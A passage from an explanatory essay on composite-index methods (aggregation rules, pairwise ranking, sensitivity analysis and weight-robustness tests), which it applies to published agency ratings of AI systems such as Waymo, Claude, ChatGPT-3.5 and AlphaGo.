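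Adding one to every level would remove the zeros, but it would also change how much a lowest-level rating reduces the score. On the original scale, a system with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 0 has a geometric mean of 0, below the 1 of a system with 1 on everything. After renumbering, the first system scores 3.83 and the second scores 2. A better approach would be to set a separate minimum for each component that a system must meet to count as an agent, and then average the levels of each system that passes.

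A geometric mean also works badly with min-max scaling based on the systems being compared, because the lowest system on each component gets a zero, which makes its total zero. ChatGPT-3.5 has the least autonomy of the four systems, and AlphaGo is lowest on the other three components, so both would score zero, even though ChatGPT-3.5 is well ahead of AlphaGo on every mean of the original levels. Fixed goalposts avoid this as long as no system is at the minimum.

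### Counting wins instead of adding scores

In a weighted sum or a geometric mean, the weights determine trade-offs. The Handbook recommends a different method for builders who want them to express importance. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo developed the version it describes, which works like a series of elections in which each component votes for the system that scores higher on it:

1. Compare two systems. Give each one the weights of the components on which it scores higher, and split the weight of any tied component equally.
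2. Do this for every pair.
3. List every possible ranking of all the systems. For each ranking, add up the weight that supports the higher-placed system in every pair.
4. Choose the ranking with the most support.

This table compares the four AI systems with all components weighted equally. Each cell shows the share of the total weight that favors the system in that row over the system in that column.

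| | Waymo | Claude | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | – | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Claude | 0.375 | – | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | – | 0.75 |
| AlphaGo | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | – |

The ranking with the most support is Waymo, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo, with a total of 4.875. The runner-up, which swaps Waymo and Claude, has a total of 4.625.

The method needs no normalization because it uses only the order of the systems on each component. It doesn't matter whether the steps between levels are equal or whether the levels start from 0 or 1, so the method suits ratings like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's well.

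The method that the Handbook calls "non-compensatory" ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If Waymo's generality fell from 2 to 0, Waymo would still beat Claude by 0.625 to 0.375. Claude would win on the arithmetic mean, by 3.25 to 3, and Waymo's geometric mean would be zero. The method stops a large lead on one component from offsetting several small losses, but it penalizes a score far below the other system's no more than one slightly below it. Builders who want to penalize serious weaknesses should therefore not choose it just because of its name.

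A component with more than half the weight can also decide every comparison in which two systems differ on it. Suppose an expert gives generality 60 points out of 100, efficacy 20, and autonomy and goal complexity 10 each. ChatGPT-3.5 then beats Waymo by 0.6 to 0.4 because it is one level ahead on generality, even though Waymo is ahead on the other three components. A weighted average with the same weights puts Waymo ahead by 2.8 to 2.7. The Handbook therefore advises against giving any one indicator more than half the total weight.

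The pairwise results can also form a cycle. Suppose three agents have these levels:

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If agent A beats B on two of three components, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, three rankings tie for the most support at equal weights. Unequal weights often break such ties, and adding components can too. In an example the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, translated into 60 indicators, country a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. The ranking with the most support is b, c, a, which overrides only the narrowest of the three victories. Such cycles become more likely as the number of systems or components grows. When they occur, adding or removing one system can reverse the order of two others.

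Computing the result is difficult for long lists. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index could be ranked in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, too many to check one by one, so a builder would need an algorithm that doesn't check every ranking.

The Handbook compares the three approaches on the Technology Achievement Index, with equal weights throughout. These are some of the ranks among the 23 countries:

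| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Counting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Norway | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 20 | 22 |

The choice of aggregation rule can matter more than the choice of weights for a country with uneven scores, such as Korea. The Handbook tried five weighting methods on the same data, and Korea ranked between second and sixth under all of them, but it fell to sixteenth with a geometric mean. Korea has many patents but very low figures for royalties and the internet, and multiplying the components lets those low figures pull the overall score down sharply.

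Counting wins also produces only a ranking. A regulator could use it to decide which agents to examine first, but couldn't write a rule for every agent above a certain score, because no agent has a score of its own. An agent could move up the ranking because its competitors got worse. To set a fixed threshold, the builder needs one of the averages or a separate limit on each component.

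## Testing how much a ranking depends on the builder's choices

Korea's drop under a geometric mean shows the effect of changing only one choice. A builder also chooses the components, the normalization, the weights and the method for filling gaps in the data, and another builder could reasonably make different choices for all of them. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the index under many combinations of choices to measure how far the ranks move. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause most of the movement.

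### Recalculating the index thousands of times

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola tested composite indicators this way in a 2005 article, and all three also worked on the OECD Handbook, which describes the procedure in detail. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, meaning that a computer draws the choices at random over and over:

1. List every choice that a reasonable builder could have made differently.
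2. Give each choice a set of options or a range of values, and decide how likely each option is to come up.
3. Draw one option at random for every choice.
4. Recalculate the index with those options and record each system's rank.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. For each system, report the median rank and an interval that covers most of its ranks, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile.

An agent whose interval runs from 3 to 11 finished between third and eleventh in about 90% of runs. The interval depends on which options the builder listed and how likely each was to be drawn, so it doesn't mean the same thing as a confidence interval. For example, a builder who rarely draws the geometric mean will get narrower intervals for agents with uneven scores.

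The same simulation can include errors in the data. If five raters scored an agent's autonomy, each run can use the score of one rater chosen at random. Some combinations of options don't work, however. For example, z-scores are negative for systems below the average, and a geometric mean doesn't work with negative numbers.

Rank intervals can also make a comparison look more doubtful than it is. Suppose one agent's interval is 3 to 9 and another's is 5 to 11. The intervals overlap, but if the first agent scores at least as high as the second on every indicator, it never ranks behind the second in a run that uses a weighted sum. The builder should also publish, for each pair of systems, how often one finishes ahead of the other.

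To summarize the movement of the whole list, the Handbook uses the average shift in rank:

average shift = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_M − b_M|) / M

Here, a is a system's rank in the published index, b is its rank in one recalculation, and M is the number of systems. If the top two of four systems swap places, the average shift is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5.

### First-order and total effects

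The simplest way to find out which choices matter is to change them one at a time. This can miss a lot. Suppose an agent gets these ranks under two weighting methods and two aggregation rules:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 |
| Experts' weights | 5 | 13 |

If a builder starts with equal weights and an arithmetic mean, changing either choice alone leaves the agent in fifth place. The agent drops to thirteenth only when both change, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

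Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures each choice's effect with two numbers. The first-order index is

S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y)

where Y is the result, such as an agent's rank, and X is one of the choices. This is the formula that Paruolo and colleagues use for a component's importance, with choices in place of components. In the example, if all four combinations are equally likely, the average rank is 7 and the variance is 12. The average rank is 5 with equal weights and 9 with the experts' weights, and the variance of those two averages is 4. The weighting method therefore has a first-order index of 4/12, or 0.33. The aggregation rule has the same index by the same calculation.

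The two indices add up to 0.67, and the interaction accounts for the other third of the variance. A choice's total index includes every interaction that the choice takes part in:

S_T = E(V(Y | all the other choices)) / V(Y)

If the aggregation rule is arithmetic, changing the weights doesn't change the rank, so the variance is 0. If the rule is geometric, the rank is 5 or 13 depending on the weights, so the variance is 16. The average of the two variances is 8, and dividing it by the total variance of 12 gives the weighting method a total index of 0.67. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts toward every choice involved.

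A builder with time to settle only one disagreement should pick the choice with the highest first-order index, since settling it is expected to reduce the variance most. The builder can safely fix a choice at any of its options only if its total index is about zero. The Handbook's method takes n(k + 2) runs to calculate both indices, where k is the number of choices and n is typically in the hundreds or thousands. With six choices and n = 1,000, that makes 8,000 runs, which is easy when each run only computes a weighted sum for each of a few dozen agents.

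### Testing the Technology Achievement Index

The Handbook applies this method to the Technology Achievement Index twice. The first test covers the 23 leading countries and varies five choices:

- **Normalization:** min-max, z-scores or the raw data.
- **Components:** all eight indicators, or any seven of them.
- **Aggregation:** an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or counting wins.
- **Weighting method:** budget allocation, the analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt.
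- **Expert:** one of 20 people, whose own weights apply whenever the weighting method relies on experts.

On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. In some of the runs that counted wins, the average shift reached nine places. The leaders and laggards were still distinguishable, but countries in the middle of the table generally moved a lot. Sweden's rank varied least and Korea's varied most.

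The second test assumes that everyone has agreed on an arithmetic mean. It covers 72 countries, many of them with missing data, so it also varies how the builder fills the gaps. The rankings were much more stable this time. These are the sensitivity indices for the average shift in rank:

| Choice | First-order, test 1 | Total, test 1 | First-order, test 2 | Total, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 0.245 | 0.425 | – | – |
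| Components | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | – | – | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Sum | 0.499 | 1.597 | 0.550 | 1.453 |

In the first test, the weighting method explains only 4% of the variance by itself but 33% when its interactions are included. A builder who looked only at first-order indices might have dismissed it. Some of the interaction comes from the design of the test, because the choice of expert has no effect in runs that use benefit of the doubt. But much of it is real. For example, the Netherlands ranked about 6th when a geometric mean was combined with budget allocation, and about 16th when counting wins was combined with the analytic hierarchy process. Interactions caused more than half of the variance in rank for most countries,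 and 73% for the United Kingdom.

Once interactions are included, leaving out an indicator affected the ranking about as much as changing the aggregation rule, but some indicators mattered far more than others. Dropping royalties lowered the Netherlands' rank under every aggregation rule. When the Handbook dropped telephones and electricity together in a separate check, 18 of the 23 countries kept the same rank and the other five moved by no more than two places.

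The choice of method for filling in missing data had almost no effect on the ranking, even when the estimates were poor. Malaysia was assigned 234 patents per million people, which the Handbook calls unrealistic, but its rank still barely changed with the method used. This may not hold for AI agents. Developers often leave whole groups of safety fields blank, and the rank of an agent missing three of four components would depend heavily on how the builder filled them in.

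The low figures for normalization are also easy to misread, because the options tested (min-max, z-scores and raw data) are all linear scales. Switching to a logarithmic scale, which the test never included, would change many scores a great deal in an agenticness index that includes time horizons. A sensitivity index measures only the effect of the options the builder included, so a choice can look harmless because its most important alternative is missing.

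The Handbook concludes that an index is unlikely to be robust if its builders disagree about the aggregation rule. It recommends choosing the rule first, based on the index's purpose. For instance, a builder who thinks great autonomy can't make up for having no goals has no reason to include an arithmetic mean among the options.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre carries out statistical audits of indices at their developers' request. According to Saisana and colleagues, it has audited indices including the Global Innovation Index, the Environmental Performance Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. Someone building an AI index could ask for a similar outside audit, or at least publish the data and code so that others can run one.

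### Exact tests for the weights

For a weighted sum, a builder can check how much the weights matter without running simulations. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) call a comparison fully robust if it holds under every possible set of weights. They prove that this happens exactly when one system dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high on every component. For any other pair, some set of weights will reverse the order.

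Dominance also doesn't depend on the distances between levels. A builder can count the step from level 3 to level 4 of autonomy twice as much as the step from 2 to 3, or replace a linear scale with a logarithmic one, without changing which system has more autonomy. This makes dominance well suited to ratings of AI agents, since nobody has shown that the steps on those scales are equal.

In many pairs, neither member dominates the other, but the two are still far from tied. For these pairs, Foster and colleagues mix the builder's weights with arbitrary ones, giving the builder's weights a share of 1 − r and the arbitrary weights a share of r. When r = 0, only the builder's weights count, and when r = 1, any weights are allowed. They borrow the idea from decision theory, where 1 − r represents how confident someone is in an initial estimate.

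The robustness of a comparison is the largest r at which the leader can't fall behind. To find it, let A be the leader's advantage in the overall score at the chosen weights, and let B be the other system's largest advantage on any single component. The arbitrary weights do the most damage when they all go on that component. The leader's advantage is then (1 − r)A − rB, which reaches zero when

r = A / (A + B)

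If the other system isn't ahead on any component, B is zero and r is 1.

In the earlier example, System P scores 8 and 4 on the two components, and System Q scores 5 and 6. P leads by 0.5 at equal weights, so A is 0.5. Q leads by 2 on the second component, so B is 2, and r is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. A mixture of r allows every set of weights in which no component loses more than a share r of its original weight, so P stays ahead or ties as long as neither component loses more than 20% of its weight. The two systems tie when the first component's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

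Changes to fixed goalposts count as changes to the weights in this test, provided that no score hits a cap.

The method also works for a geometric mean if the builder first takes the logarithm of every score. For P and Q, this gives r = 0.07 instead of 0.2. P still leads, by 5.66 to 5.48, but cutting the first component's weight by a little over 7% would put Q ahead. A comparison can therefore have the same winner under two aggregation rules but be much less secure under one.

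### How robust the HDI's rankings are

Foster and colleagues apply their test to the 2004 HDI, which was still an equally weighted arithmetic mean. Three comparisons among the top ten countries show that the gap in overall scores is a poor guide to how robust a ranking is. The component columns show the higher-ranked country's score minus the other country's.

| Comparison | Overall lead | Health | Education | Income | Robustness |
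|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | −0.037 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 14.3% |

Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada, but Australia scores higher on every component, so it stays ahead under any weights. Raising the weight on health by 0.10, taken equally from education and income, is enough to put Canada ahead of Ireland. Iceland leads the United States by twice that margin, yet a large enough weight on income would reverse their order.

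Only four of the 45 comparisons among the top ten countries are fully robust, and 25 have a robustness below 25%. Switzerland ranks ninth, ahead of the Netherlands, but that comparison has a robustness of 0.6%. When newspapers report such a difference as a win for one country, they are reporting a result of the choice of weights.

The full ranking is much more robust. Of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries, about 70% are fully robust, and about 92% have a robustness of at least 25%. This is partly because many pairs consist of countries at very different levels of development.

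Comparisons over time were less robust. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) found that more than two-thirds of countries' HDI improvements between 1980 and 2013 weren't robust to the alternative weights they considered. A developer's claim that a new version of its agent is more agentic would need the same kind of check, since an update that adds tools can also add approval steps.

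### Why correlated components make rankings stable

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in an earlier version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, also tested the Index of Economic Freedom and three versions of the Environmental Performance Index:

| Index | Components | Pairs that are fully robust |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 4.2% |
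| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% |

The three environmental versions use the same data, and each country's score is the same in all three. The shorter versions merge several components into one before the test begins, which hides disagreements among those components. For example, one country might be ahead of another on air quality and behind it on water, but a version that merges the two shows only that it is ahead on their average. A builder could use this to make an index look more robust than it is, so the test should start from the most detailed components whose weights are open to dispute.

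The number of components isn't what causes the difference. If a builder copied one component three times and split its weight among the copies, every comparison would be exactly as robust as before. What matters is how often the components disagree about which of two systems is ahead. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation based on ranks, captures this directly. It is the share of pairs on which two components agree about the order, minus the share on which they disagree. With two components and no ties,

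share of pairs that are fully robust = (1 + τ) / 2

For the two-component environmental index, τ is −0.053, which gives the 47.4% in the table. When an index has more components, the lowest τ between any two of them limits the share of comparisons that can be fully robust. The lowest τ in the 2004 HDI is 0.55, so at most 78% of its comparisons could have been fully robust.

Dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of unrelated components grows. Two unrelated components rank half of all pairs in the same order, four do so for an eighth of pairs, and seven for one in 64. In an agenticness index with four unrelated components, most comparisons should therefore depend on the weights. Dominance is much more common in the HDI than it would be if its components were unrelated, because rich countries tend to have long life expectancies and good schools.

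A stable ranking doesn't show that the index measures the right thing. If someone ranked people's intelligence by averaging their height in the morning, at noon and in the evening, changing the weights would hardly affect the ranking, but it would still rank people by height. Similarly, an agenticness index made of three coding benchmarks would be very robust but would mostly measure coding ability.

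Foster and colleagues point out that the correlations that make the HDI robust also led one of them, McGillivray, to call it redundant. They ask whether there is an ideal balance between robustness and redundancy. For agenticness, it seems better not to look for one. The components should come from the definition, and if they rank many agents differently, those agents differ in ways that a single number can't capture. Choosing components that correlate more strongly would make the ranking more consistent, but it would measure something other than agenticness.

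Saisana and colleagues similarly tell index builders that a narrow index can be very stable and a broad one very volatile without the narrow one being better. They recommend treating robustness as a property of a conclusion drawn from an index, not of the index itself. The Technology Achievement Index is good evidence that Finland is one of the leading countries, because Finland stays near the top under every weighting and aggregation method that the Handbook compares separately, but the index is poor evidence that the Netherlands is sixth.

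### What makes an alternative defensible

The result of each test depends on which alternatives the builder allows. If any weights are acceptable, a critic can reverse any comparison in which neither system dominates the other, by putting all the weight on one component. If each weight can change by only 1%, almost any ranking will pass. Neither result is very informative unless the builder can justify the limits.

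A weighting is defensible if someone who understands what the index is for could argue for it without knowing which systems it favors. This rules out giving zero weight to anything the definition treats as essential, and searching through many weightings for one that puts a particular product first. The simplest way to guard against such a search is to publish the limits on the weights before calculating any ranks.

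Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, base their limits on the lowest and highest weights that people agree each component may have. People who can't agree on whether autonomy should get 30% or 40% might still agree that it should get at least 20%. The choice of limits can change which country ranks higher. If each of the HDI's three weights must be at least 0.25, Iceland stays ahead of the United States. If the minimum is 0.2, income can get a weight of 0.6, which puts the United States ahead. Both minimums sound reasonable, so neither country is clearly ahead.

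Asking experts about trade-offs could give firmer limits than asking them about weights. Suppose they all say that an agent that loses one level of autonomy would need a time horizon between 2 and 20 times as long to make up for it. On the same scales as before, with autonomy in levels from 0 to 5 and time horizon on a logarithmic scale, autonomy's weight must then be between about half and twice that of time horizon. In an index with only these two components, autonomy's weight can range from 0.32 to 0.67.

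A builder with limits like these can still test a weighted sum without a simulation. The gap between two systems changes linearly with the weights, so if the leader is ahead at every corner of the permitted set, it is ahead throughout the set. With two components, that means checking the lowest and highest permitted weights on one of them, 0.32 and 0.67. Foster and colleagues show that this works for any limits that can be written as linear inequalities, such as "autonomy counts for at least as much as generality".

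The test should also limit which components a run can leave out. In the Handbook's tests, each run had a one-in-nine chance of using all eight indicators and otherwise left one out. This treats the published list as no more plausible than any list with one indicator missing. That may be fair if the indicators are interchangeable signs of technological progress, but it would be much harder to defend for an agenticness index with four components, where most runs would leave out part of the definition. It would be more sensible to let runs drop one of two tests of the same component. The Handbook notes that it could have used different probabilities, and it calls the technology index non-robust only if the options tested reflect real disagreement among experts.

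About 70% of the HDI's comparisons hold under all possible weights, which answers the objection that wide enough ranges will make any index look fragile, although the objection is true of close comparisons. The mixture test also avoids much of the argument about ranges, because it measures how far the weights would have to move to reverse a comparison, and readers can judge whether a move that large is reasonable. If a panel of experts chose the weights, the spread of their answers helps readers judge this. For example, a robustness of 10% means little if the experts' weights for a component range from 10 to 40 points out of 100.

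A wide range of weights sometimes accurately reflects what people know. If specialists in agent safety disagree about whether generality should count for a tenth or a half of the index, a test that varies its weight only slightly would hide that disagreement. Narrowing the range makes sense once someone has found a reason to prefer one end of it.

Seth (2021), in *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators*, recommends keeping equal weights and testing the rankings against a set of alternative weights. Foster and colleagues suggest publishing the robustness of each comparison next to the scores. They compare this to reporting a statistical estimate with its t-ratio, which shows how large the estimate is relative to its standard error. A leaderboard of 30 agents would need 435 robustness figures, one for each pair. Readers could ignore most of them, and the most useful would be those for agents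 in neighboring places and for agents on either side of a regulatory threshold.

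## How rankings of AI systems by agency change with the weights

For most pairs of AI systems with published agency scores, no choice of weights can change which one ranks higher. One exception is first place in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, where a Waymo car ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at equal weights but below it if generality is given enough weight. The levels published by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and by Presgraves are enough to rank their systems under any weighting.

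The calculations below use a weighted sum and treat the steps between levels as equal. Both tables are short, and their scores are old or provisional, so the results are better evidence of how much weights can matter than of which current system is most agentic.

### Which pairs the weights can reverse

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems form six pairs. Each row below lists one pair, starting with the system that scores higher when all components are weighted equally. The row then shows that system's level on each component minus the other system's. In the last column, a component's name stands for its weight.

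| Pair | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Overall lead | When the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, AlphaGo | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 1.75 | Never |
| Claude, AlphaGo | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 1.50 | Never |
| Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.75 | Never |
| Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | 1.00 | Generality > 2 × autonomy + 2 × efficacy + goal complexity |
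| ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0.75 | Autonomy > efficacy + goal complexity + 2 × generality |
| Waymo, Claude | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | Generality > autonomy + efficacy |

In three pairs, one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. In the other three, one system scores higher on autonomy and the other scores higher on generality.

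Waymo and Claude are both at level 4 for goal complexity, so that component doesn't affect which ranks higher. Claude overtakes Waymo only if generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. For example, if goal complexity gets 20% of the weight, generality must get more than 40%.

Which weights are reasonable depends on what the index is for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect generality with how much human labor AI could replace, and efficacy with how much harm an agent could cause. An economist studying jobs might put 50% on generality, 30% on goal complexity and 10% each on autonomy and efficacy, which gives Claude 3.3 and Waymo 3.0. A safety regulator might put 35% each on autonomy and efficacy, 20% on goal complexity and 10% on generality. Waymo would then lead by 3.8 to 3.2.

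### How often each reversal happens

Some reversals need much more lopsided weights than others. One way to compare them is to treat all weightings as equally likely and calculate the share that reverse the order. *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) defines this share as the volume of weightings that favor one alternative divided by the volume of all permitted weightings. If each weighting counts as one vote, this is the alternative's share of the vote against the other.

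When the trailing system is ahead on only one component, there is a simple formula. Suppose that component has weight w₀, and the trailing system overtakes when

w₀ > a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where the multipliers a₁ to aₙ are zero or more. The share of weightings in which it overtakes is

1/(1 + a₁) × 1/(1 + a₂) × … × 1/(1 + aₙ)

The derivation goes like this:

1. To pick a weighting at random, draw an independent number E for each component from the exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t). Dividing each number by the total gives weights that add up to 1, with all weightings equally likely.
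2. Dividing everything by the same total doesn't change which side of the inequality is larger. The answer is therefore the chance that E₀ > a₁E₁ + … + aₙEₙ.
3. For given values of E₁ to Eₙ, that chance is e^(−a₁E₁) × … × e^(−aₙEₙ).
4. Because the numbers are independent, each factor can be averaged separately. The average of e^(−aE) is the integral of e^(−at) × e^(−t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + a).

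The formula gives the right answer for Systems P and Q from the first section. Q leads when w₂ > 1.5w₁, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. This is correct because Q leads whenever the first component's weight is below 0.4, which is 40% of the possible weightings.

The multipliers for Claude to pass Waymo are 1 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy and 0 for goal complexity. Claude therefore passes Waymo in 1/4 of weightings (1/2 × 1/2 × 1). AlphaGo passes ChatGPT-3.5 in 1/12 of weightings (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3), and ChatGPT-3.5 passes Waymo in 1/18 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2).

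Four systems have 24 possible orders, but apart from ties only four of them can occur:

| Ranking | Share of weightings |
|---|---|
| Waymo, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 2/3 |
| Claude, Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 7/36 |
| Waymo, Claude, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | 1/12 |
| Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, Waymo, AlphaGo | 1/18 |

The ranking at equal weights holds in two thirds of all weightings. Waymo comes first more often than Claude, but it can fall to third, while Claude is always first or second. The choice of mean also matters, since Claude would lead Waymo in 34% of weightings under a geometric mean.

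These shares depend on how the builder divides agency into components. Suppose someone split generality into two components, range of subjects and range of tasks, and Claude was one level ahead of Waymo on both. Claude would then lead whenever the combined weight of those two components exceeded that of autonomy and efficacy. By symmetry, that happens in half of all weightings, up from a quarter before the split, even though neither system has changed.

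Treating all weightings as equally likely also gives a lot of influence to extreme ones. With four components, one of them gets more than half the total weight in half of all weightings. Seth and McGillivray would exclude weightings that put all the weight on one component, because doing so defeats the purpose of measuring several.

### Weightings closer to equal

Waymo's lead over Claude has a robustness of 20% under the weight-mixture test, which mixes the builder's weights with arbitrary ones. The two systems tie when generality has 40% of the weight and the other components have 20% each. ChatGPT-3.5's lead over AlphaGo has a robustness of 43%, and Waymo's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 has a robustness of 50%.

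Athanassoglou calculates the share of weightings for any size of mixture, which adds something to the test. Foster and colleagues find the point at which a reversal first becomes possible, and the share shows how common reversals are beyond that point. Here are the shares for the three reversible pairs:

| Arbitrary weights in the mixture | Claude passes Waymo | AlphaGo passes ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 passes Waymo |
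|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 75% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

Just past the 20% mark, Claude leads under almost no weightings. A builder who is fairly confident in equal weights can therefore be fairly confident that Waymo leads, if the levels are right.

The rankings of other close pairs are much less secure. In one of Athanassoglou's examples, two alternatives score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1.5 on four indicators, for averages of 2.5 and 2.625. When 10% of the weight is arbitrary, the trailing alternative wins in 9% of weightings, and when 25% is arbitrary, it wins in 31%. The gap between the averages is half the gap between Waymo and Claude, but the trailing alternative has a much larger advantage on its best indicator than the trailing system in that pair does.

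Direct limits on the weights are easier to explain than mixtures. Suppose each of the four components must get between half and twice its equal share, or 12.5% to 50% of the total. Seth and McGillivray prove which weightings are the corners of such a set, and only the corners need checking. Here there are 12 corners, which assign 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% to the components in different orders.

Within these limits, five of the six pairs never reverse. Even under the weights most favorable to the lower-ranked system, AlphaGo scores 0.125 below ChatGPT-3.5, and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 0.25 below Waymo. Only Claude can overtake Waymo, in 23/240 of the permitted weightings, or about 10%. If every weight had to be at least 20%, Waymo would never fall behind Claude.

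### What one level of error does

A small change in the scores can affect the relative ranking of Waymo and Claude more than a large change in the weights. If Claude's autonomy score rises from 3 to 4, both systems average 3.50. Claude then leads whenever generality has more weight than efficacy, as it does in half of all weightings.

That change isn't hard to justify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Level 4 requires a system to do every task by itself in certain circumstances, and a company that lets Claude work freely inside a closed test environment could say that Claude meets this requirement. Someone could also lower Waymo's autonomy to 3 because its cars may ask for human help in unusual situations, which would produce the same tie.

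There are 16 ways to change one of these two systems' levels by one. The table covers all of them:

| Change | Result at equal weights | Weightings in which Claude leads |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waymo by 0.25 | 1/4 |
| Claude up, or Waymo down, on autonomy, efficacy or goal complexity | Tie | 1/2 |
| Claude up, or Waymo down, on generality | Tie | 4/9 |
| Claude down, or Waymo up, on autonomy or efficacy | Waymo by 0.50 | 1/6 |
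| Claude down, or Waymo up, on goal complexity | Waymo by 0.50 | 1/8 |
| Claude down, or Waymo up, on generality | Waymo by 0.50 | None |

Every one-level change in Claude's favor produces a tie, and two of the changes in Waymo's favor put it ahead under any weighting. Keeping the weights close to equal doesn't help settle a tie. Athanassoglou proves that when two alternatives tie at the original weights, the share of weightings that favors each one is the same however close the weights stay to the original ones.

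Dominance can also depend on a single level. Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 have the same generality, so if ChatGPT-3.5 should have been scored one level higher on generality, it would lead Claude in 1/8 of weightings. One more level of autonomy would put AlphaGo ahead of Claude in 1/27 of weightings. Only Waymo's dominance over AlphaGo would hold after any single one-level error.

For this pair of systems, a second rater would be more useful than further debate about the weights, because raters often differ by a level, while Claude ranks higher only when the weights are far from equal.

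### Six systems on the Autonomous Agency Scale

Presgraves's six systems form 15 pairs, which can be compared on either the engaged or the idle scores. In the engaged scores, one system dominates the other in 12 pairs, Hermes and Manus have identical scores, and two pairs depend on the weights. In the idle scores, 12 pairs never reverse and three depend on the weights. These are the five possible reversals:

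| Period | Reversal | Condition on the weights | Share of weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Siri passes Claude Code | Temporal persistence > 2 × cognitive + environmental + creative + goal formation | 1/24 |
| Engaged | ChatGPT passes Claude Code | Temporal persistence > 2 × cognitive + 2 × environmental + creative + goal formation | 1/36 |
| Idle | Siri passes Claude Code | Temporal persistence > cognitive + creative | 1/4 |
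| Idle | Siri passes Manus | Temporal persistence > 2 × cognitive + 2 × creative | 1/9 |
| Idle | Siri passes ChatGPT | Temporal persistence > 2 × cognitive + social + 2 × creative | 1/18 |

All five require a heavy weight on temporal persistence (keeping memory and identity between sessions). If each weight must stay between half and twice its equal share (7.1% to 28.6%), four of the five become impossible. The fifth, Siri passing Claude Code on the idle scores, happens in about 8% of the permitted weightings.

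The scores behind these reversals are open to dispute. Presgraves gives Claude Code a 1 for temporal persistence when engaged, the level for systems that keep context only within a single session. Level 2 requires retrieving data from earlier sessions. With a 2, Claude Code would have the same engaged scores as Hermes and Manus, and neither Siri nor ChatGPT could overtake it. Presgraves excludes abilities that come only from third-party extensions, so a company that adds a memory tool to Claude Code might reasonably give its own setup a 2.

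When idle, Siri scores only on temporal persistence, where it gets 2 points. Presgraves says that Siri does almost nothing when idle beyond background indexing on the device, and that it is debatable whether to credit the assistant or the device for this. If the device gets the credit, Siri scores zero on everything when idle, and changing the weights cannot reverse the order of any of the 15 idle pairs.

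Twelve of the 15 pairs are fixed, far more than the one in 64 expected if the seven components were unrelated. The components probably agree this often partly because they all use the same progression of levels, so a system designed to act unprompted tends to score high on all of them. Airi is such a system, and it is in five of the 12 fixed pairs in each period. Among the other five systems, seven of the ten pairs are fixed.

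A list of similar products would probably have more pairs whose order changes with the weights, just as the order of the HDI's top ten countries depends more on the weights than the full ranking does. The six systems here, which include Siri and a coding agent, differ so widely that they are more like the full list of countries than the top ten.

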